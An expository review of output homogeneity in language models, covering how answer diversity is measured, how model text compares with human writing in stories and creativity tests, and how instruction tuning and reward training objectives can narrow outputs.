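# Output homogeneity in language models: why their text varies less than human writing, and where in the network the narrowing arises

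## What output homogeneity is and how it is measured

Output homogeneity is the tendency of a language model to give similar answers when it receives the same open question many times. Its opposite, output diversity, is how much the answers to one prompt differ from one another. The subject mostly concerns chat assistants, which developers have trained to follow instructions. It matters most for requests with no single right answer, such as requests for a story, a slogan or a name.

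Requests for a metaphor illustrate output homogeneity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, gave the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" fifty times to each of 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Another language model then labelled what nearly all of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4%. These shares overlap because 132 answers offered several metaphors; among the 617 that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1%. The figures pool all 15 models and are not the rate for any one of them. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, print one answer to a near-identical prompt from each of three training stages of four open models, and all twelve compare time to a river. Time is a favourable example, because most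 of the eleven other topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, among them love, silence and food, drew more varied answers.

### Three facts under one name

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) made the metaphor prompt a standard example and distinguished two meanings of "homogeneity". A third meaning needs a different kind of evidence.

One form of homogeneity is repetition within a model. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open questions from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models. They scored how similar in meaning the answers in each batch of 50 were, with identical texts scoring 1. The average score was above 0.8 in 79% of the batches. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but this is a weak baseline because any two answers to the same question share a topic.

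Another form of homogeneity is agreement between models. Jiang and colleagues measured it by comparing answers from different models in pairs, and found average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models of the Qwen family returned the same nine words. Agreement between models can vary independently of how much each model repeats itself. Suppose ten models each have one fixed metaphor for time, and all ten metaphors differ. Each model always repeats itself, but a user who consults all ten gets ten ideas. Now suppose ten models each draw on the same hundred metaphors with the same frequencies. None of them repeats itself much, but the other nine offer the user nothing that the first doesn't.

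The remaining meaning is that models vary less than people do, which neither of the other two facts establishes. Testing it requires a human baseline, meaning texts by many different people who answered the same prompt, measured in the same way as the model's answers. People have long compared time to a river, a habit Schaeffer and colleagues trace back to Heraclitus, so without human answers nobody can say whether 80.5% is more than people would produce. It also matters whether the human answers come from one person or many, since one person who answered the same question fifty times would probably repeat himself too. The usual comparison sets fifty answers from one model against one answer each from fifty people, which is the right one if the worry is that many people will take their text from the same model.

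### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer adds an adjustment to each token's vector, based on information from that token and the ones before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

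After the last layer comes the output head, a matrix that converts the final hidden state into one score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into next-token probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next token. After the words "Time is a", then, the model supplies a probability for every possible continuation, and "river" may hold most of the total. Every layer contributes to that distribution, so a preference for "river" could take shape early in the stack or late. (The logit lens, which applies the output head to the hidden states of middle layers, is one way to look.)

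Two settings of the sampling program directly affect diversity. One is the temperature, T in the formula. At T = 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values exaggerate the differences between them, and higher values reduce them. The other setting is top-p. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps only the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. Jiang and colleagues used T = 1 and p = 0.9, and several later studies copied these settings.

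### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, each of which adjusts the weights of the same network. Olmo 3, a family of open models with a checkpoint released after every stage, gives a rough idea of the stages' relative sizes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists what went into the 7-billion-parameter versions.

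The first stage of training produces a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a large text corpus. For Olmo 3, the main corpus held 6 trillion tokens. A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Given "Write a metaphor about time", it may well write another exercise instead of a metaphor. All later training is called post-training.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example prompts with finished answers. The Think branch of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million such examples, with answers written by two other language models. This affects diversity because the new model learns to imitate whatever range those two models had.

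Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers raters will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Both methods normally include a term that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The KL weight, β, sets the strength of that term, and a larger β keeps the model closer. Olmo 3 Think was trained with DPO on about 200,000 pairs.

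The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and training raises the probability of attempts that pass. Olmo 3 Think's RLVR stage used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. A program can't check a metaphor, so if all the rewards come from such checks, any effect on metaphors must come indirectly from training on other tasks.

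### Entropy and the effective number of options

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its options. In bits, it is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

and two to the power of H is the effective number of options, meaning the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. Take an invented case in which only three words can follow "Time is a". If "river", "thief" and "teacher" have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.56 bits and there are 2.9 effective words, nearly the full three. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the entropy is 0.56 bits, or 1.5 effective words. The same three words are still possible, but a reader who sampled ten times would expect "river" nine times.

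Sampling settings affect these two distributions differently. With top-p at 0.9, the even distribution is unchanged, because it takes all three words to reach 0.9. In the lopsided one, "river" reaches 0.9 alone, so the program discards the other two words and always picks "river". Raising the temperature can undo part of the concentration. At T = 2, the lopsided probabilities become roughly 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12, or 2.3 effective words, but "river" still leads because temperature never changes the order.

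A real model behaved similarly. Fortier and colleagues gave a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters a light instruction tuning and asked it for metaphors on five topics. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the most common image for a topic accounted for 39% of answers on average. Its share rose to 48% when they lowered top-p to 0.7, and fell to 30% with top-p switched off and to 28% at a temperature of 1.2. Changing the settings made a different image the most common in only one case.

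Small differences in entropy at each token add up over an answer. If every token in a twenty-token sentence had the entropy of the even example, regardless of what came before, the sentence would have about 31 bits of entropy, or over two billion effective sentences. With the lopsided example, it would have about 11 bits, or some 2,300 effective sentences. Both figures count "Time is a quiet river" and "Time is a silent river" as different sentences, but a person asking about homogeneity usually wants to count them as the same.

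Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting the answers into ideas first and computing the entropy over the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for the images in their 750 metaphors and got an effective number of 6.23, but only 1.86 among the answers that committed to one metaphor. The difference comes almost entirely from a few models that offer several metaphors to choose from, so it matters what a study counts as one answer. An effective number near two can mean two equally common images or, as in the committed answers, one dominant image and a scattering of rare ones.

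### Measuring wording

Sorting answers into ideas is slow and depends on the sorter's judgement, so most studies use automatic scores. The simplest scores measure lexical diversity, the variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the usual score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number of n-grams. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) averages this ratio over single words, pairs and triples.

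Three invented answers show what such a score misses:

- Time is a river that carries everything away.
- Years flow past us like water toward the sea.
- Hours drift downstream, and nobody swims back.

The three sentences contain 24 words with no repeats, so the single-word ratio is 1.0, the highest possible, even though all three express one idea. "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a candle" express three ideas, but they contain 12 words, only 6 of them distinct, so the ratio is 0.5. A study that relied on this score alone would wrongly rank the first set as more varied.

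Lexical and semantic measures can disagree just as sharply on real data. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Olmo 3 Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the lexical rise may not reflect greater variety between stories, since base models tend to get stuck repeating a phrase, which alone lowers an n-gram count. For this sort of reason, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses one group of scores for the overlap between two answers and another for the richness of vocabulary within a single answer. In the outputs that Guo and colleagues tested, lexical and semantic diversity were almost uncorrelated (−0.14). However, their scores cover one answer to each of many prompts, so a model can score well even if it gives similar answers whenever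 the same prompt is repeated.

N-gram ratios also shrink as a sample grows, because common words recur. This can distort comparisons between models and people when the sample sizes differ. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) had 50 answers per prompt from each model but only about three from humans, so a pooled ratio would have shown a large gap from sample size alone. The study therefore measured the overlap of character sequences between pairs of answers and averaged the scores.

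### Measuring meaning

Scores for semantic diversity start from a sentence-embedding model, a separate network that turns a whole text into one vector and places texts of similar meaning in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For n answers with embeddings e(1) to e(n), semantic diversity is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

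D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(e(i), e(j))), summed over all pairs i < j

Many papers instead report the average similarity, 1 − D. Jiang and colleagues' figure of 0.8 is an average similarity and corresponds to a semantic diversity of 0.2.

An average over pairs is easy to compute, but it barely changes once the answers are already varied. If answers fall into m equally common kinds, identical within a kind and completely different between kinds, the average distance between two answers drawn at random is 1 − 1/m. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed a measure that avoids this problem, based on the effective number of species that ecologists use to describe the diversity of a habitat. The Vendi score divides the table of similarities between all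 pairs of answers by the number of answers, n, and computes the eigenvalues of the result. These add up to 1, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. In the example above, the score equals the number of kinds. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.4.

One weakness of the Vendi score is that it depends on the number of answers, so two scores are comparable only when the samples are the same size. For example, if every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8, sixteen answers score 2.7 and fifty score 3.5.

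In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on data in which they controlled the number of categories, how evenly the texts were spread across them, and how far apart the categories were. In the metaphor example, these correspond to the number of different images, how much more often the river appears than the others, and how much the other images differ from a river. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three, and Graph Entropy did best overall. Each dataset held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not carry over to fifty answers to one prompt.

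All these measures share the faults of the embeddings they use, including sensitivity to text length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites two studies in which longer texts were closer together in embedding space, so a training stage that only makes answers longer could look like a loss of ideas. The results also depend on the choice of embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model essays on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the average distances were nearly equal, at 0.825 and 0.824. With an embedding of style, they were 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the model essays. Pooling the topics probably helps explain the near-equal distances in meaning, since essays on different subjects are far apart whoever wrote them.

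Some researchers ask a language model to rate diversity directly. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared such ratings with embedding and n-gram scores and found that all three led to similar conclusions about which generation methods gave the most diverse output. The three measures agreed less well on individual sets of ten answers. As the judge's rating rose through its five levels, the n-gram scores neared their maximum by the second or third level, while embedding distance kept rising to the fifth. Schaeffer and colleagues object that using a language model to judge the similarity of language-model text is circular, because such judges favour text that resembles their own.

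Human judgement would be the natural way to measure diversity, but it is hard to get. Guo and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant, who found in 2021 that there is a notable gap between automatic scores and human ratings of diversity, and that people struggle to rate sets of more than ten texts. The homogeneity studies described here draw between sixteen and a hundred answers per prompt, too many for a person to rate reliably.

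## Comparisons of model text with human writing

The most direct comparisons of model and human writing use stories, because some internet forums collect stories that different people wrote for the same prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users reply to story ideas with stories. For each prompt they kept two human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. The two writers had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither is likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models wrote two stories per prompt. Four were frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were open models with around 30 billion parameters, and three were checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from successive post-training stages.

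Thennal D K and Hatzel showed annotators a reference story and two candidates and asked which candidate's narrative was closer to the reference. Two annotators judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them. In 28 triplets, one model wrote the reference, a different model wrote one candidate, and a person wrote the other. The annotators chose the model's story 91% of the time. In another seven, one candidate came from the same model as the reference, and the annotators chose it every time. When a person had written the reference and one of the candidates, the annotators still chose the model's story in 8 of 11 triplets.

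A hundred triplets are too few to compare individual models, so the researchers automated the judgement. GPT-5 broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared the results. This method matched the annotators' choices 82% of the time, slightly less often than the annotators agreed with each other. Across all the models, when a model had written the reference story, the closest match was usually another story by the same model. That story was judged closer in 80% to 90% of its comparisons for most models, while human stories were judged closer in only 9% to 17% of theirs. When a human had written the reference, the other human story was judged closer in 30.8% of its comparisons with model stories, below the 50% expected if human and model stories were equally close to the reference.

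A person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's, as one would expect if models write something like an average story. Suppose that stories are points in space and that human stories scatter around a centre, with an average squared distance of v from it. The average squared distance between two independent human stories is then 2v, but between a human story and a model story at the centre it is only v, because the model story adds no spread of its own.

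When GPT-5 judged the triplets directly and Thennal D K and Hatzel kept only its most confident answers, the human story's rate was 6.8% against the frontier models, 21.6% against the mid-sized models and 50.0% against the small Olmo checkpoints. They conclude that frontier models approach a generic version of what people write, while the small models write stories unlike anyone's. The human rate therefore depends on both where the model stories lie and how widely the human stories spread. In the example above, it would also reach about 50% if the model stories formed a tight cluster whose squared distance from the centre was v. How often model stories match others from the same model or from different models is better evidence of homogeneity. GPT-5 is a questionable judge in a test that includes GPT-5.2, but the human annotators' choices show the same pattern.

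### The choice of human baseline

The size of the gap between model and human text depends on which human writing a study uses as its baseline. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used three baselines: 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, 230 stories by 28 writers who had revised their work in workshops, and 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and used the author's own ending as the human text. Four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, from the base model to the finished assistant, each wrote five endings per cut.

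One measure was the share of sentences that a classifier labelled as expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity. In the human endings, this share was about 41% for *The New Yorker*, 26% for the workshop stories and 23% for StoryStar. The finished assistant's three averages were around 20% or a little less, and differed by at most 3.3 percentage points. The gap between human and assistant endings therefore depended mostly on the human source. It was about 21 points for *The New Yorker* but only 6 or 7 for the other two. A comparison with StoryStar alone would have shown a small gap. The r/WritingPrompts study may likewise have found a smaller gap than it would have found against professional fiction.

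Li and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this evenness reflects good editing, although some of it could, since editors also cut excess emotion and smooth out erratic plots. First, the base model used emotional sentences more often than the human authors, and post-training reduced their frequency to below the human level. Second, the finished model is farthest from *The New Yorker*, the most heavily edited of the three sources.

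Most of these measures do not concern output diversity. The share of emotional sentences is an average. The unevenness with which an ending moves between topics was 22% below the human level for *The New Yorker*, but it describes variation inside a single text. Stories could all move evenly between topics and still have different plots. The closest measure to output diversity is the variance of writing style across stories, which in the finished model was about half that of the human authors, but even these stories each had a different beginning. The model and the human authors also continued the same beginnings, which constrain topic and tone, so Li and colleagues expect larger gaps in free writing.

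### Creativity tests

Researchers first noticed the problem in people who wrote with a model's help. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Padmakumar and He (2024) found in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* that text written with an instruction-tuned model had less varied content. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), writers who used ChatGPT produced stories that were individually more creative but more like one another. Everyone in such an experiment uses the same model or closely related ones, so the similarity might disappear if people used different models.

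Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving three standard creativity tests to seven models from seven developers and 102 people recruited online. In the alternative uses test, respondents list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In forward flow, they are given a starting word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the last. In the divergent association task, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett embedded each respondent's answers to a prompt as a single text and measured the average cosine distance between respondents within each group. They reported the gap between people and models as an effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 counts as large.

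| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |
| Alternative uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 1.1 |

When respondents were scored individually for originality, the models did slightly better than people on two of the three tests and slightly worse on the third, forward flow. Mixing models from different developers added little variety, as five models from the Llama family differed from one another almost as much as unrelated models did (0.441 against 0.445).

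The last row of the table comes from a control for answer length. Wenger and Kenett's first version of the alternative uses prompt included sample answers such as "fly a kite", and the models responded with longer phrases than people did, which could by itself have raised their similarity scores. Removing the samples brought the lengths closer together and raised the models' average distance from 0.427 to 0.459. Wenger and Kenett then discarded every answer longer than one word. The models were still more alike than the people, but the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. They conclude that the substance of the answers explains the difference. The control supports this for the half of the gap that remains, but the other half may partly reflect phrasing and partly the ideas lost with the longer answers.

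The study compared only seven models, which make 21 pairs per prompt. Each model appears in six of those pairs, so the study's very small p-values, which treat the pairs as independent, overstate its certainty. The human data are more reliable. Some recruits may have used a chatbot, but this would make people's answers look more alike and so hide part of the gap. Wenger and Kenett also compared their recruits' answers with answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common, and found broadly similar variability.

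### One model against many people

Wenger and Kenett collected one set of answers from each model and one from each person. Studies more often compare many answers from one model with one answer from each of many people, which is harder to interpret. People's answers vary both because each person answers differently from one occasion to the next (variance w) and because people differ from one another (variance b). Two answers from the same person therefore have an average squared distance of 2w, and two answers from different people have one of 2w + 2b. Even if a model perfectly imitated one typical person, the average squared distance between its answers would be 2b lower than the group's.

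Such a shortfall doesn't show that the model varies less than a person would. The story studies partly address this. In the r/WritingPrompts study, annotators found stories by different models closer to each other than to human stories, so treating each model as a separate author doesn't remove the gap. Li and colleagues compared five endings that a model wrote for the same beginning, and found that their style varied less than half as much in the finished assistant as in the base model. The mismatch between one model and many authors can't explain that narrowing, but the baseline here is a base model instead of human writing, and no author wrote five endings to one story.

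Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, measured both kinds of variation. Their first task asked which colour goes with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In the human data, participants chose from 88 colours for each of 199 words, and did so twice. The distance between a person's two choices shows how much that person varies, and the distance between choices by different people shows how much the population varies. For each word, the diversity score is

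d = (1/n) × Σ |E(own, s) − E(pop, s)| / √2, summed over all n participants s

where E(own, s) is the perceived difference between the participant's two colours and E(pop, s) is the difference between people's colours. If everyone's choices came from the same narrow range of colours, the score would be close to zero. It rises when people are consistent with themselves but disagree with others. The human average was 15.82. One weakness is that each participant supplies only one pair of choices per word, so chance alone keeps the score above zero even if everyone draws from the same broad range of colours. The score is more useful for comparing populations than as an absolute quantity.

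In the other task, respondents answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering model then estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a given animal or politician. Among people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

Murthy and colleagues simulated a population with a single model by either raising the temperature or putting a description of a person before each question, with a race, gender, home town, age and job. As controls, they replaced the description with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, either intact or scrambled. None of the ten models they tested came close to human diversity on these measures, and preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that tuning. All ten had 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. The models also had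 to write colour codes, while the people clicked on colours they could see, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the design tests whether simulated people differ from one another in the way that real people do, which fifty samples from one model can't show.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known claims about homogeneity come from a study by Jiang and colleagues, who collected 31,250 human judgements of model answers but no human answers to the same questions. In their leading example, a metaphor about time, they described 1,250 answers from 25 models as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

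In September 2026 Schaeffer and colleagues published a reanalysis of 2,150 answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, along with answers they had collected from 15 newer models. The reanalysis did not support the two clusters, which had appeared in a plot that reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. In the newer data, such plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, and three clustering methods applied to the embeddings themselves found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the images in the answers Jiang and colleagues had shared, and found a river in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and some form of weaving in 3.3%. One dominant image is more concentrated than two equal ones would be, but the rarer images show that the models sometimes produce alternatives without any special prompt.

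A more serious criticism concerns the null, the similarity to expect if the models were not unusually homogeneous. The original study used a weak baseline of answers to unrelated questions. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.72 when identified by clustering the embeddings and 0.70 when identified by having a language model label the ideas.

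Of the different-idea pairs, 32% scored above the original study's threshold of 0.8 when clustering defined the ideas, and 20% did when the language model defined them. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% for answers to the same question. An effect remains, since their rate is two to three times the null rate, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

The stricter null still doesn't use human answers, so it could be lower or higher than the similarity between people. It could be lower because it excludes pairs that share an idea, and two people asked about time might well both write about a river. It could be higher because models wrote both answers in every pair and may share a style that people don't. Only human answers would show which matters more, and with them the remaining effect could shrink or grow. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect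 human answers to three prompts from crowd workers, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They did reproduce one original result. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805 in their newer models, so later models had not become more varied by this measure.

The dispute also concerns remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling rule that excludes more unlikely tokens when the model is more confident. Most pairs of answers stayed highly similar, and the researchers called for solutions at the training stage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that earlier human evaluations don't show that min-p increases diversity, and that the failure of one sampling rule is not evidence about whether prompts can help. They tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics. The most effective one, which described the model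 as a poet known for startling images, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary.

It is less clear that this produced more ideas. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The share of unclassifiable answers also roughly doubled.

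The studies with human baselines suggest that prompting closes only part of the gap. Wenger and Kenett told their models to be as bold and original as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models on the alternative uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, about two fifths of the way to the human 0.738. Asking for bland, soulless answers also raised the distance, to 0.492. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories in their group and asked for one as different as possible. The stories remained much closer to each other than to human ones.

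In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues make more modest claims than those quoted in the reanalysis. They describe the two clusters as regions in a two-dimensional plot, say that the unrelated answers are not a matched baseline, and present training as one part of a broader solution. The story comparisons and the creativity tests provide better support for the claim that models vary less than people.

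### Base models and their training text

The comparisons so far mainly concern post-trained models. The natural human baseline for a base model is the text it was trained on, although that text consists of documents rather than answers to a shared prompt. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, studied Olmo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data. They took openings of three to five tokens from the training text and compared the next two to four tokens in the original with those a model generated.

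Most openings have only one continuation in the data, so Wu and Farnia could not measure the spread for each opening. They instead used a measure related to the Vendi score that works across many openings. It is the entropy of the opening–continuation pairs, computed from a table of their similarities, minus the entropy of the openings alone. Its exponential is roughly an effective number of distinguishable continuations. The values below come from samples of 20,000 and are comparable only within a column.

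| Source of the continuation | Olmo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Model, plain sampling | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Model, top-p of 0.9 | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Model, always the most probable token | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

The models fell 8% to 12% short of their training text even with plain sampling, which excludes no tokens. The shortfall ranged from about 2% to 11% with openings of 8 to 32 tokens and continuations of 16 to 64, and it was smallest after long openings. These models had around a billion parameters, but three larger models, with up to 7 billion, also fell short.

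Another result makes it harder to conclude that base models are too narrow. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compares two averages at the end of base training, for Olmo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and for eight Pythia models. One is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The other is the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The two were equal. If p is the distribution of the real text and q is the model's, then

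cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p, q)

where the last term measures the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. If the cross-entropy equals the model's own entropy, that entropy must be at least as large as the entropy of the text. On average, then, the model's next-token distribution is no narrower than the real one.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. The equality is an average over tokens that follow real text, so the model could still be too narrow in some contexts. Most of those tokens presumably follow far more context than three to five tokens. Wu and Farnia measured how similar whole continuations are in meaning and form, after the model had begun continuing from its own words. A model can be well calibrated on real documents and still drift toward common phrases when it writes by itself.

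For base models, this suggests that some of the narrowing may exist before post-training, but that it is modest when the sampling program uses the model's full probabilities. Using a different measure, however, Li and colleagues found that the style of the base model's endings to *New Yorker* stories varied about six times as much as that of the human authors. They describe the base model as writing in too many directions at once, and part of this spread may be incoherence. The r/WritingPrompts study has no base-model results to compare because the base model failed to write coherent stories.

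### Cause and location

Researchers could not identify the cause of a gap from a human baseline alone, even a perfect one. A finished assistant differs from a group of human authors in its training text, example answers, raters' preferences and sampling settings, all at once. Li and colleagues list several explanations that fit their results equally well. Raters may prefer conventional endings, instruction data may contain too much businesslike prose, rewards for checkable answers may favour ordinary story structures, and reward models may score literary writing too low. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one factor at a time and retrain the model.

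Text alone also can't show where in the network the narrowing arises. Suppose two models both compare time to a river in 45 of 50 answers. In one, the hidden states may represent only a river from the early layers on. In the other, they may also represent alternatives, such as a thief or a candle, until the last few layers give nearly all the probability to "river". If both models end with the same next-token probabilities, their answers are statistically identical, and comparing them with human writing can't distinguish the two models.

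## What the training objectives predict

Each training stage optimizes a known formula, so researchers can derive which distribution of answers would score best under it. If that distribution is narrow, successful training should reduce diversity.

### Imitating example answers

Instruction tuning minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y) over the example answers, where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. (Logarithms in this section are natural unless a figure is in bits.) Suppose the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" comes with one example answer, "Time is a river". The loss is 0.69 if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.9. It reaches zero only at a probability of 1, so any probability on another metaphor raises the loss. More generally, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) state in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if nothing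 restricts the distributions a model can produce, training on one target answer per prompt favours a model that always gives that answer.

Suppose the same prompt appears many times with different answers, and q(y) is the share of each answer in the data. The average loss is the entropy of q plus KL(q, p), the mismatch between q and the model's distribution p. Training can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If half the examples compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a candle, the model with the lowest loss uses the three comparisons in the same proportions. A model that always wrote about a river would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to half the examples. The loss therefore pushes the model to put probability on every common kind of answer in the data, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls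 mode covering.

Real instruction datasets mostly have one answer per prompt, but they contain many similar prompts. Since all the prompts train the same weights, training on an answer to one request for a metaphor affects how the model answers others. Base training also supplies a single continuation for most long contexts, yet trained base models still have about as much next-token entropy as real text. One answer per prompt therefore doesn't have to cause collapse. Collapse is more likely if training repeats a small dataset until the model memorizes it, or if similar prompts have similar answers.

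### The optimum of reward training

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p, p₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, which in practice has usually been through instruction tuning already. The distribution that maximizes this objective is

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

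where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(p, p\*)

The first term is fixed, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p\*. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to p\*. DPO has the same optimum.

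The constant Z cancels when one compares two answers, a and b:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, the KL weight determines how much that small advantage raises the answer's probability.

| KL weight β | Odds in favour of the better answer | Its share | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% | 2.00 |
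| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 1.79 |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 1.04 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of preference data, a reward gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time. At β = 1, the trained model gives the two answers in the same proportions in which raters choose them. At β = 0.02, it gives the better answer almost every time. These values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

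### Targets with a single mode

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings make the optimum narrow, so even perfect training would lose diversity. They call an optimum multimodal if it gives all high-reward answers a high probability. By this definition, the optimum often has only one mode when the KL penalty is weak and rewards vary. With a penalty weight of β = 0.001, which they describe as a common choice, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers that were equally likely before training about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

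They also find that the optimum often has one mode when all correct answers earn the same reward but have very different starting probabilities. This can happen in RLVR, where a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose a model starts with 45% of its probability on one correct solution, 5% on another and 50% on wrong answers. With a small β, the wrong answers almost disappear and the correct ones end up with about 90% and 10%. The ratio between the correct ones stays nine to one at any β. *SAGE* (2026) describes the update as multiplicative, so an answer that starts out rare stays rare compared with equally good ones.

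At the optimum, diversity among good answers falls only when their rewards vary. With equal rewards, the effective number of correct solutions in the example is 1.4 both before and after training. The optimum preserves the existing imbalance between solutions, so a model that began with an even spread over correct solutions would keep that spread.

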